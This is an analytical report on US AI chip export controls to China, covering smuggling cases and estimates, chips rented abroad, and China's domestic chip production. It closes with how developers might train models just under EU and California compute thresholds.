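The H200 was meant to allow more sales to China. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In the six months to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips of this class to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to congressional records described in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The requests may overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more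 than they need. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000, but Tencent, Baidu and BYD got permission for all the chips they requested.

Few of these chips arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 by May 2026 but none had received any, and that a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had started but were very few. Beijing caused part of the delay. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that China first allowed the sales in the quarter before the one that ended in October. In that later quarter, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from the sales, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue, and then stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with approval. A forecast of Chinese imports based only on American licensing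 policy would have been far too high.

### How chips reach China unlawfully

Indictments and press investigations describe three types of participant in diversion.

- *Shell buyers* are companies with little or no real business that buy chips in a third country and send them on. They usually handle small volumes.
- *Third-country cloud firms* run actual data centres, which gives them a reason to order thousands of chips directly from a server maker. Some allegedly pass part of the order on to China.
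- *Resellers* find customers inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, so many of them advertise openly.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. As of December 2024, sellers claimed to have a combined stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since anyone can claim to have stock. It also estimates that smugglers' profits in three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

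In the best-documented large case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth of them went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

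Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang is a fugitive, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea doesn't by itself establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China or whether Liaw and Chang are guilty.

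Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its thresholds. The timing is one sign of adaptation, though it could also reflect the general rush to buy AI chips.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered about 86,000. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but the inventory doesn't show where they went. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

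American authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations. Its authorities questioned a former executive but did not find enough evidence to bring charges against that person.

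In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that Americans need a licence to export to. Lawmakers and the Treasury secretary had publicly criticised the delay in doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that diversion occurred. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues.

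Several smaller cases have stronger evidence. For example, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in a case against the company Hao Global, and a plea deal indicates that the chips reached China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. His testimony makes it hard to deny that chips are smuggled, but doesn't show how many.

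The alleged routes also reflect where the rules applied. Both large cases run through Southeast Asia. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to 43 countries, partly because of concerns about diversion, but Singapore and Malaysia were not among them. Data centres there could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The region's ports and data centres would have made it a likely route anyway, so the missing licence requirement is only part of the explanation.

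### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate combines two simulations, one based on chips that leave legal supply chains and the other on sales inside China. Each simulation runs many times with randomly drawn values for its uncertain inputs, which produces a spread of results.

The *diversion model* starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total comes from two cases that no court has fully resolved.

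Epoch AI then assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, were diverted to China. It applies a further discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 percent. Finally, it divides by the share of diverted capacity that investigators and journalists detect, to account for undetected smuggling.

A rough version of the calculation takes the middle of each range. This gives 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for all the other cases, a total of 191,000. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves about 153,000. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, then

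153,000 / 0.25 = 612,000 H100e.

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The *resale model* multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI also assumes that vendors and brokers handle a median of 82 percent of smuggled chips. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 144,000.

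For 2025, the model uses a wider range for the number of vendors and allows for much larger vendors during the months of the H20 restriction, when one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. The model's median for the whole period is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because some of its cases rest on indictments with specific quantities. The median result is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this is close to the higher of the two models' medians, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging the draws raises the median.

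Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. But the models share some evidence, since five of the cases are on both lists and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may be the ones prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

### How much depends on the detection rate

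Epoch AI gives two different estimates of the detection rate. The main text gives a median of 25 percent (10 to 80 percent), but a note gives 24.5 percent (10 to 60 percent). The simulation probably used the note's figures, because they are consistent with a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is √(10 × 60) ≈ 24.5 for the note's interval and √(10 × 80) ≈ 28 for the main text's.

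The next table repeats the rough calculation with different detection rates. The last column averages each result with the resale model's 700,000, assuming diversion gets 60 percent of the weight.

| Share of smuggling detected | Diversion model (H100e, rough) | Blend (H100e, rough) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,198,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 647,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 433,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 395,000 |

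Changing only the assumed detection rate moves the diversion estimate across almost all of its published interval, and there is little evidence for what the rate is. Epoch AI's comparison figures are 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Diverted servers may be easier to detect than false accounting entries because they are large and have serial numbers, but they may also be harder to detect because they can leave the country where investigators are looking for them.

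Using a single detection rate for all cases may also be a mistake, because a scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people and leaves more records than a sale of fifty chips, and so should be easier to find. Suppose investigators have already found every scheme as large as the two biggest, and detect a quarter of the rest. The rough calculation then gives 129,000 H100e for the large cases and 96,000 for the small ones. The total of 225,000 is below the lower bound of Epoch AI's interval.

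That assumption is probably too optimistic. If prosecutors are right, the Supermicro scheme ran for more than two years before the public heard of it, and another of the same size could be running now. The resale evidence also points to a higher total. But the calculation shows that the estimate depends on how many large schemes remain hidden, and the list of known cases includes only two large ones.

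### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS produced the earliest of the three estimates, a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Its simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small volumes from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order much larger volumes from chip makers and server builders, and send part of them to China. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of their orders on reported cases where possible and otherwise guessed.

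ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. All three estimates appear below in H100 equivalents (H100e), with 90 percent intervals. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100e.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
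| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows differ for 2024 because ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, while Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as including many A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. Several of the documented smuggling cases involve A100s, although ChinaTalk argues, plausibly, that smugglers would only bother with the best chips.

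For 2025, the estimates differ mainly in the type of chip they assume was smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or the newer B300s, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumes. The *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most widely available model on the grey market, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be from the same generation. This evidence favours Epoch AI's assumption, although Megaspeed is the case in which diversion is least certain.

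The three medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk adopted CNAS's number for 2024, Epoch AI used CNAS's vendor volumes in its resale model, and all three rely on much the same newspaper investigations. A single piece of news can also change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

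The estimates make it hard to believe smuggling was trivial, since even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, exceeds all the H20s China bought legally. They are much less useful for judging whether smuggling rose or fell after a particular rule, because the uncertainty for a single year is larger than any plausible effect of the rule.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies may have obtained more computing capacity by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its estimate for smuggled chips is 452,000 H100e, and the figure for chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the rules is about 400,000.

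ChinaTalk calls this the least certain of its estimates. It added up known and reported clusters, chiefly one that Oracle is building for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported ones. Lease data support the general picture. Chinese technology companies rent about 65 percent of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to S&P Global figures in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. But that figure doesn't show how many advanced chips the data centres contain.

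ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can train large models on these chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But if all the chips in a training run are in Johor, the distance to Shenzhen hardly affects how fast the run goes. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

The October 2023 rule required a licence to export chips to third countries if they were for a company headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover or exclude a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented them to such a company. Companies treated this arrangement as a lawful way to avoid the controls. *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, describes a May 2025 policy statement that made training AI models for Chinese companies on rented chips a warning sign of possible military use,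 but not a breach in itself.

BIS now says that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this surprising and notes that the agency had not enforced the rule that way. If BIS is right, much of the apparent avoidance was unlawful. Otherwise, renting was close to a textbook case of avoision, because it let Chinese firms use chips that the rule was meant to deny them.

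BIS was warned of this response early, so a lack of foresight does not explain the long delay. A commenter on the October 2022 rule wrote that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers abroad, and BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS issued a replacement in November 2026, 37 months after it had acknowledged the problem.

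The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. That threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so they have until mid-February 2027.

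## Did export controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Chinese buyers who can't get American chips can also turn to chips made at home. Critics of the export controls argue that this response will defeat the policy in the long run. They say the controls raised demand for Chinese chips and government support for making them, and that China will therefore come to depend less on American chips than it would have without the controls. Growth in Chinese production doesn't prove this, because production might have grown as much without the controls.

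Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known advocate of the view that export controls speed up China's chip industry. He told senators in December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang has a financial interest, since he values China's AI market at $50 billion. But members of the Trump administration agree with him, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the administration allowed H200 sales partly because of worries about Huawei's rise.

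Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to build a chip industry in any case, and that American chips only help it in the meantime. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations denies that Huawei is catching up at all. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that controls can slow China's chipmakers but can't stop them.

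### What China produces now

Chinese chipmakers have a growing share of the Chinese market. According to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and held 34 percent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and held 28 percent. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the combined share of all Chinese chipmakers above half.

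However, a supplier's market share also rises when its competitors sell less. IDC's growth rates imply that about 1.9 million AI chips reached Chinese customers in the first half of 2025, 1.2 million from Nvidia and 0.7 million from other suppliers. If the other suppliers had shipped the same number a year later, Nvidia's decline alone would have raised their share from 36 to about 50 percent. Their share actually rose to 66 percent, so roughly half of the gain came from higher shipments.

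Shares of chips also don't reliably indicate shares of computing capacity, and The Standard notes that IDC did not identify the Nvidia models. The Nvidia chips would amount to about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s and 1.7 million if they were all smuggled B200s, compared with roughly 340,000 for Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting its figures for rented chips, smuggled chips and chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the rules leaves about 900,000, or a third, which should be mostly Chinese chips.

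China makes few AI chips by global standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (880,000 H100e), less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce that year. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

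The chips are also weaker. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, though about the same memory bandwidth. Huawei's software is less mature too. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips seem more useful for running finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

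### Fabrication and memory

Two bottlenecks limit Chinese production, and American policy contributes to both.

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to expose each layer several times with older machines. This is slow and expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

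Huawei could compensate with larger chips, but defects make these costly. At a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips usable, the share of usable 800-square-millimetre chips is only

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12 percent.

The second bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates where the memory for that year's Ascend chips will come from:

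| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be around 1 million H100 equivalents even in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's. The estimates of smuggled memory are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

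Export controls affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways. Restrictions on finished AI chips give them customers, but restrictions on access to machines, memory and foreign factories make those customers harder to supply. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. When components are this scarce, extra demand mostly raises prices at first, although higher prices can also pay for new factories.

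The restrictions may also have helped some Chinese companies at the expense of others. Huawei bought about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC through a shell company. If it could have ordered openly, it would probably be selling more and better chips today, but SMIC would have lost Huawei's business. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is in a similar position to SMIC. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. The timing suggests a response to the December 2024 restriction, but memory makers everywhere are expanding because AI has made HBM scarce.

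Huawei is also looking for ways around the fabrication bottleneck. It plans to stack layers of circuitry, mostly with bonding machines that the controls don't cover. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But the first Ascend chip to use the technique isn't due until 2030.

### China's plans before the controls

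China was trying to build its own chips long before the October 2022 export controls. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. The government's 2017 AI strategy called for world-leading technology by 2025, and Huawei released the first version of its Ascend software in 2018. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward over 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. That goal covers different products from the 2015 target, but the ambition is much the same.

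Government funding for chips was also growing before the controls. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round was about as large as the first two combined, which fits the claim that the controls increased state support. But the second round was already about 50% larger than the first, and all three paid for many kinds of chips besides those for AI.

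Even the years before 2022 don't show what China would have done without American pressure. The first Trump administration had already begun restricting chipmaking equipment, so some of the spending in 2019 may have been a response to US policy.

It is also unclear when the comparison should start. CSIS cites a report that the A800 and H800, which stayed legal until October 2023, were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. For the same reason, there would have been little extra demand for Ascend chips, so a strong push toward Chinese suppliers more likely began after that date.

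Since then Huawei has done better than many analysts expected. In December 2025 McGuire assumed that Huawei's production that year was 800,000 chips, a deliberately high figure that was double the highest public estimates and is now Epoch AI's central estimate. His main conclusion still looks right, since even under his high assumptions Huawei's computing output in 2026 would be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's. Some of the 2025 production also depended on TSMC's silicon and foreign memory, so the total overstates what China can make for itself.

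The growth also coincided with a worldwide boom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips, supplied by Broadcom, doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. Google developed its chips even though export controls did not stop it from buying Nvidia's. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips, and they might have done so even without the controls, to save money.

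The best reason to think the controls mattered is that Chinese developers don't willingly switch to domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If Nvidia could sell freely, Huawei would probably lose customers, along with the bug reports and advice that help it improve its software. This supports the view that controls raised demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, but it doesn't show how many more chips Huawei made as a result.

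### Beijing's limits on American chips

Since 2025 China's government has also restricted purchases of American chips. It limited imports of Nvidia's H20 after the US government allowed sales to resume, and companies now need approval to import Nvidia chips that comply with American rules. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that China's government had restricted some H200 sales too.

These Chinese limits make it harder to measure the effect of the American ones. Nvidia can sell only as many chips as both governments allow, so we can't tell from a fall in its sales which government caused it. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025. Washington's licence requirement was in force for most of that quarter. Sales of zero a few months later could have been caused by Beijing. The fall in Nvidia's market share in 2026 also reflects both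 governments' decisions.

A test of American export controls has to include the Chinese government's response, even though the rules don't bind it. Beijing restricts American chips, which adds to demand for Huawei's, and how much of that extra demand to attribute to the controls depends on Beijing's motives. If it restricts American chips because it fears that Washington will cut them off again, the extra demand is partly an effect of the controls. If it would have protected its chipmakers anyway, the extra demand would have arisen without the controls. McGuire thinks Beijing almost certainly refused the H20 to bargain for better chips, in which case the restriction could end once it gets them.

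McGuire's reading has some support, because Beijing later let in some H200s, which are far more powerful than H20s. But it still restricted these imports, even though Chinese companies were short of chips. Beijing could have been both bargaining and protecting its own chipmakers.

The restrictions also weaken Huang's case for selling more. His argument depends on Chinese buyers becoming reliant on American technology, but Beijing can prevent this by limiting what they buy. Beijing may have come to fear dependence on American chips because of the controls, and it might still fear it if they were lifted. So even if Huang is right that controls sped up China's chip industry, selling more chips now might not slow it down.

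### When would extra production make up for the loss?

Suppose the United States blocks sales of H200s that China would otherwise have bought. McGuire considers a scenario with exports of 3 million in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. An H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so each counts as one H100e. Assume also that chips arrive at the start of the year and work for five years. An H100e-year is the work that one H100e does in a year. By the end of 2030, the blocked chips would have provided

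3 × 5 + 4.5 × 4 = 33 million H100e-years.

Suppose the ban causes Chinese factories to make X million extra H100e a year from 2028. These chips would provide X × (3 + 2 + 1) = 6X million H100e-years by the end of 2030, so X has to be 5.5 to make up for the loss. If the United States keeps blocking 4.5 million chips a year through 2030, the loss grows to 60 million H100e-years and X has to be 10.

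| First year of extra production | Extra H100e needed each year if the ban covers 2026–27 | Extra H100e needed each year if the ban lasts through 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 3.3 million | 6 million |
| 2028 | 5.5 million | 10 million |
| 2029 | 11 million | 20 million |
| 2030 | 33 million | 60 million |

Each year of delay makes the task much harder because chips made later have less time to run before the end of 2030. The extra 5.5 million chips needed from 2028 are more than five times the total Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year with Chinese memory.

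Huawei's production could grow quickly after that, reaching 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic Epoch AI scenario. Its *entire* production would then provide about 34 million H100e-years by the end of 2030. This total uses Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028, 15 million for 2030, and assumed values of 0.9 million for 2027 and 4 million for 2029. Even if the ban caused all of that production, it would barely make up for the smaller loss. If the ban caused half, the added production would make up for about half of that loss.

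Over a longer period, China could come out ahead. Suppose the ban continues, Huawei's production stays at 15 million H100e a year after 2030, and half of it is due to the ban. The ban would then gain China 7.5 million H100e a year and lose it 4.5 million. In 2032, China's working capacity would overtake what it would have had without the ban, and by 2036 it would have made up the accumulated loss. If production levelled off at 7.5 million instead, the ban would add only 3.75 million a year, less than the 4.5 million lost, so China would never catch up.

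The assumption about lost American chips matters just as much. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so without the controls China might have bought far more than the assumed 4.5 million a year. But if Beijing would have let in only a quarter of the H200s in 2026 and 2027, extra production of about 1.4 million H100e a year from 2028 would make up for the two-year ban by the end of 2030.

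## Do developers build models just under compute thresholds?

It is hard to tell whether AI developers build models to fit under a legal compute threshold, because they often keep their training compute secret and have many other reasons to use less of it. It was much easier to see that Nvidia had designed some of its chips to fit under the export limits, because chip makers publish what their chips can do.

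### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's provider (usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

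Amendments in 2026 delayed the Act's full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the 10²⁵ compute threshold. The threshold could still change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year.

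California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test, of $500 million.

| Law | Line | What begins there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video (indicative) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
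| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification and the systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports on new models, reports of critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |

Few companies would turn away sales to keep their revenue below $500 million. A company could put its model development in a subsidiary with little revenue, but California counts affiliates' revenue too.

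The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also creates only a presumption. A provider above it can argue that its model doesn't have the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, so staying under the threshold doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the duties.

### How the EU counts later changes to a model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model. If a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then trains it further in three updates of 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the systemic-risk duties begin.

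The rule is more lenient when another company makes the changes. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the company has no duties as a model provider because it added less than a third. If it adds 3.1 × 10²⁴, it becomes a provider and has to count the original computation too, which brings its total above 10²⁵. Companies might therefore stay just under the one-third threshold as well, although the European Commission says that few modifications may be large enough to reach it at present.

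California adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, with no one-third allowance.

### Four ways to need less training computation

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. They wrote around the start of 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines and before President Trump revoked the US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in January 2025.

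*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation and rarely adds general capabilities. But a developer could use much more, in effect continuing the original training while calling it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that 14.4 percent more computation reduces a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by 2 percent. This is the smallest change they consider statistically reliable.

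*Model reuse* means using an old model to help train a new one. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Kickstarting and reincarnation are similar techniques for systems that learn by trial and error.

*Model expansion* starts with a small trained model and adds untrained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

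*More computation at use* makes up for a weaker model by letting it work longer on each request, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. On one mathematics benchmark, increasing the number of attempts tenfold helped about as much as increasing training fivefold.

| Technique | Saving in training computation (early 2025) | Does the EU count it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | No estimate | Yes, if the provider does it |
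| Model reuse | Up to about 90% | The student's training, but not the teacher's |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Yes, both stages |
| More computation at use | About 99%, for 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per request | No |

These savings are probably too high as a guide to models near 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure for reuse rests partly on student models that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers but not necessarily as capable. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computation. Many of the expansion results come from models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure savings.

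Later work gives a more mixed picture of distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, reports that a small model learned to reason better through distillation from a larger one than through reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the computing time, though the comparison covers only the last stage of training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, finds that distillation is efficient when a teacher already exists or will train several students. If a developer has to train a teacher just to make one student, ordinary training generally uses computation more efficiently. A developer that distilled only to avoid a threshold could therefore use more computation in total.

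A developer that instead uses more computation per request must pay for it every time somebody uses the model. Pistillo and Villalobos think this may make it uneconomic as a way around the rules. Since they wrote, however, "reasoning" models that work longer on each request have become common, because the technique improves results.

### An example of staying below the line by reuse

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in Europe without taking on the systemic-risk duties. The figures in this example are invented, but the calculation uses two standard approximations. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

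The developer first trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It keeps this model to itself. The teacher then writes 4 trillion tokens of text, which takes

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer keeps the better half and mixes it with other data to train a student with 70 billion parameters, also on 15 trillion tokens:

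6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the half of the data it discarded, but need not count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. The student model's official total is therefore 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, although the whole project used about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

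The margin is small. If the teacher had generated 8 trillion tokens and the developer had kept only the best quarter, the total would have been 1.27 × 10²⁵. But the guidelines accept any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider could honestly report 9.5 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

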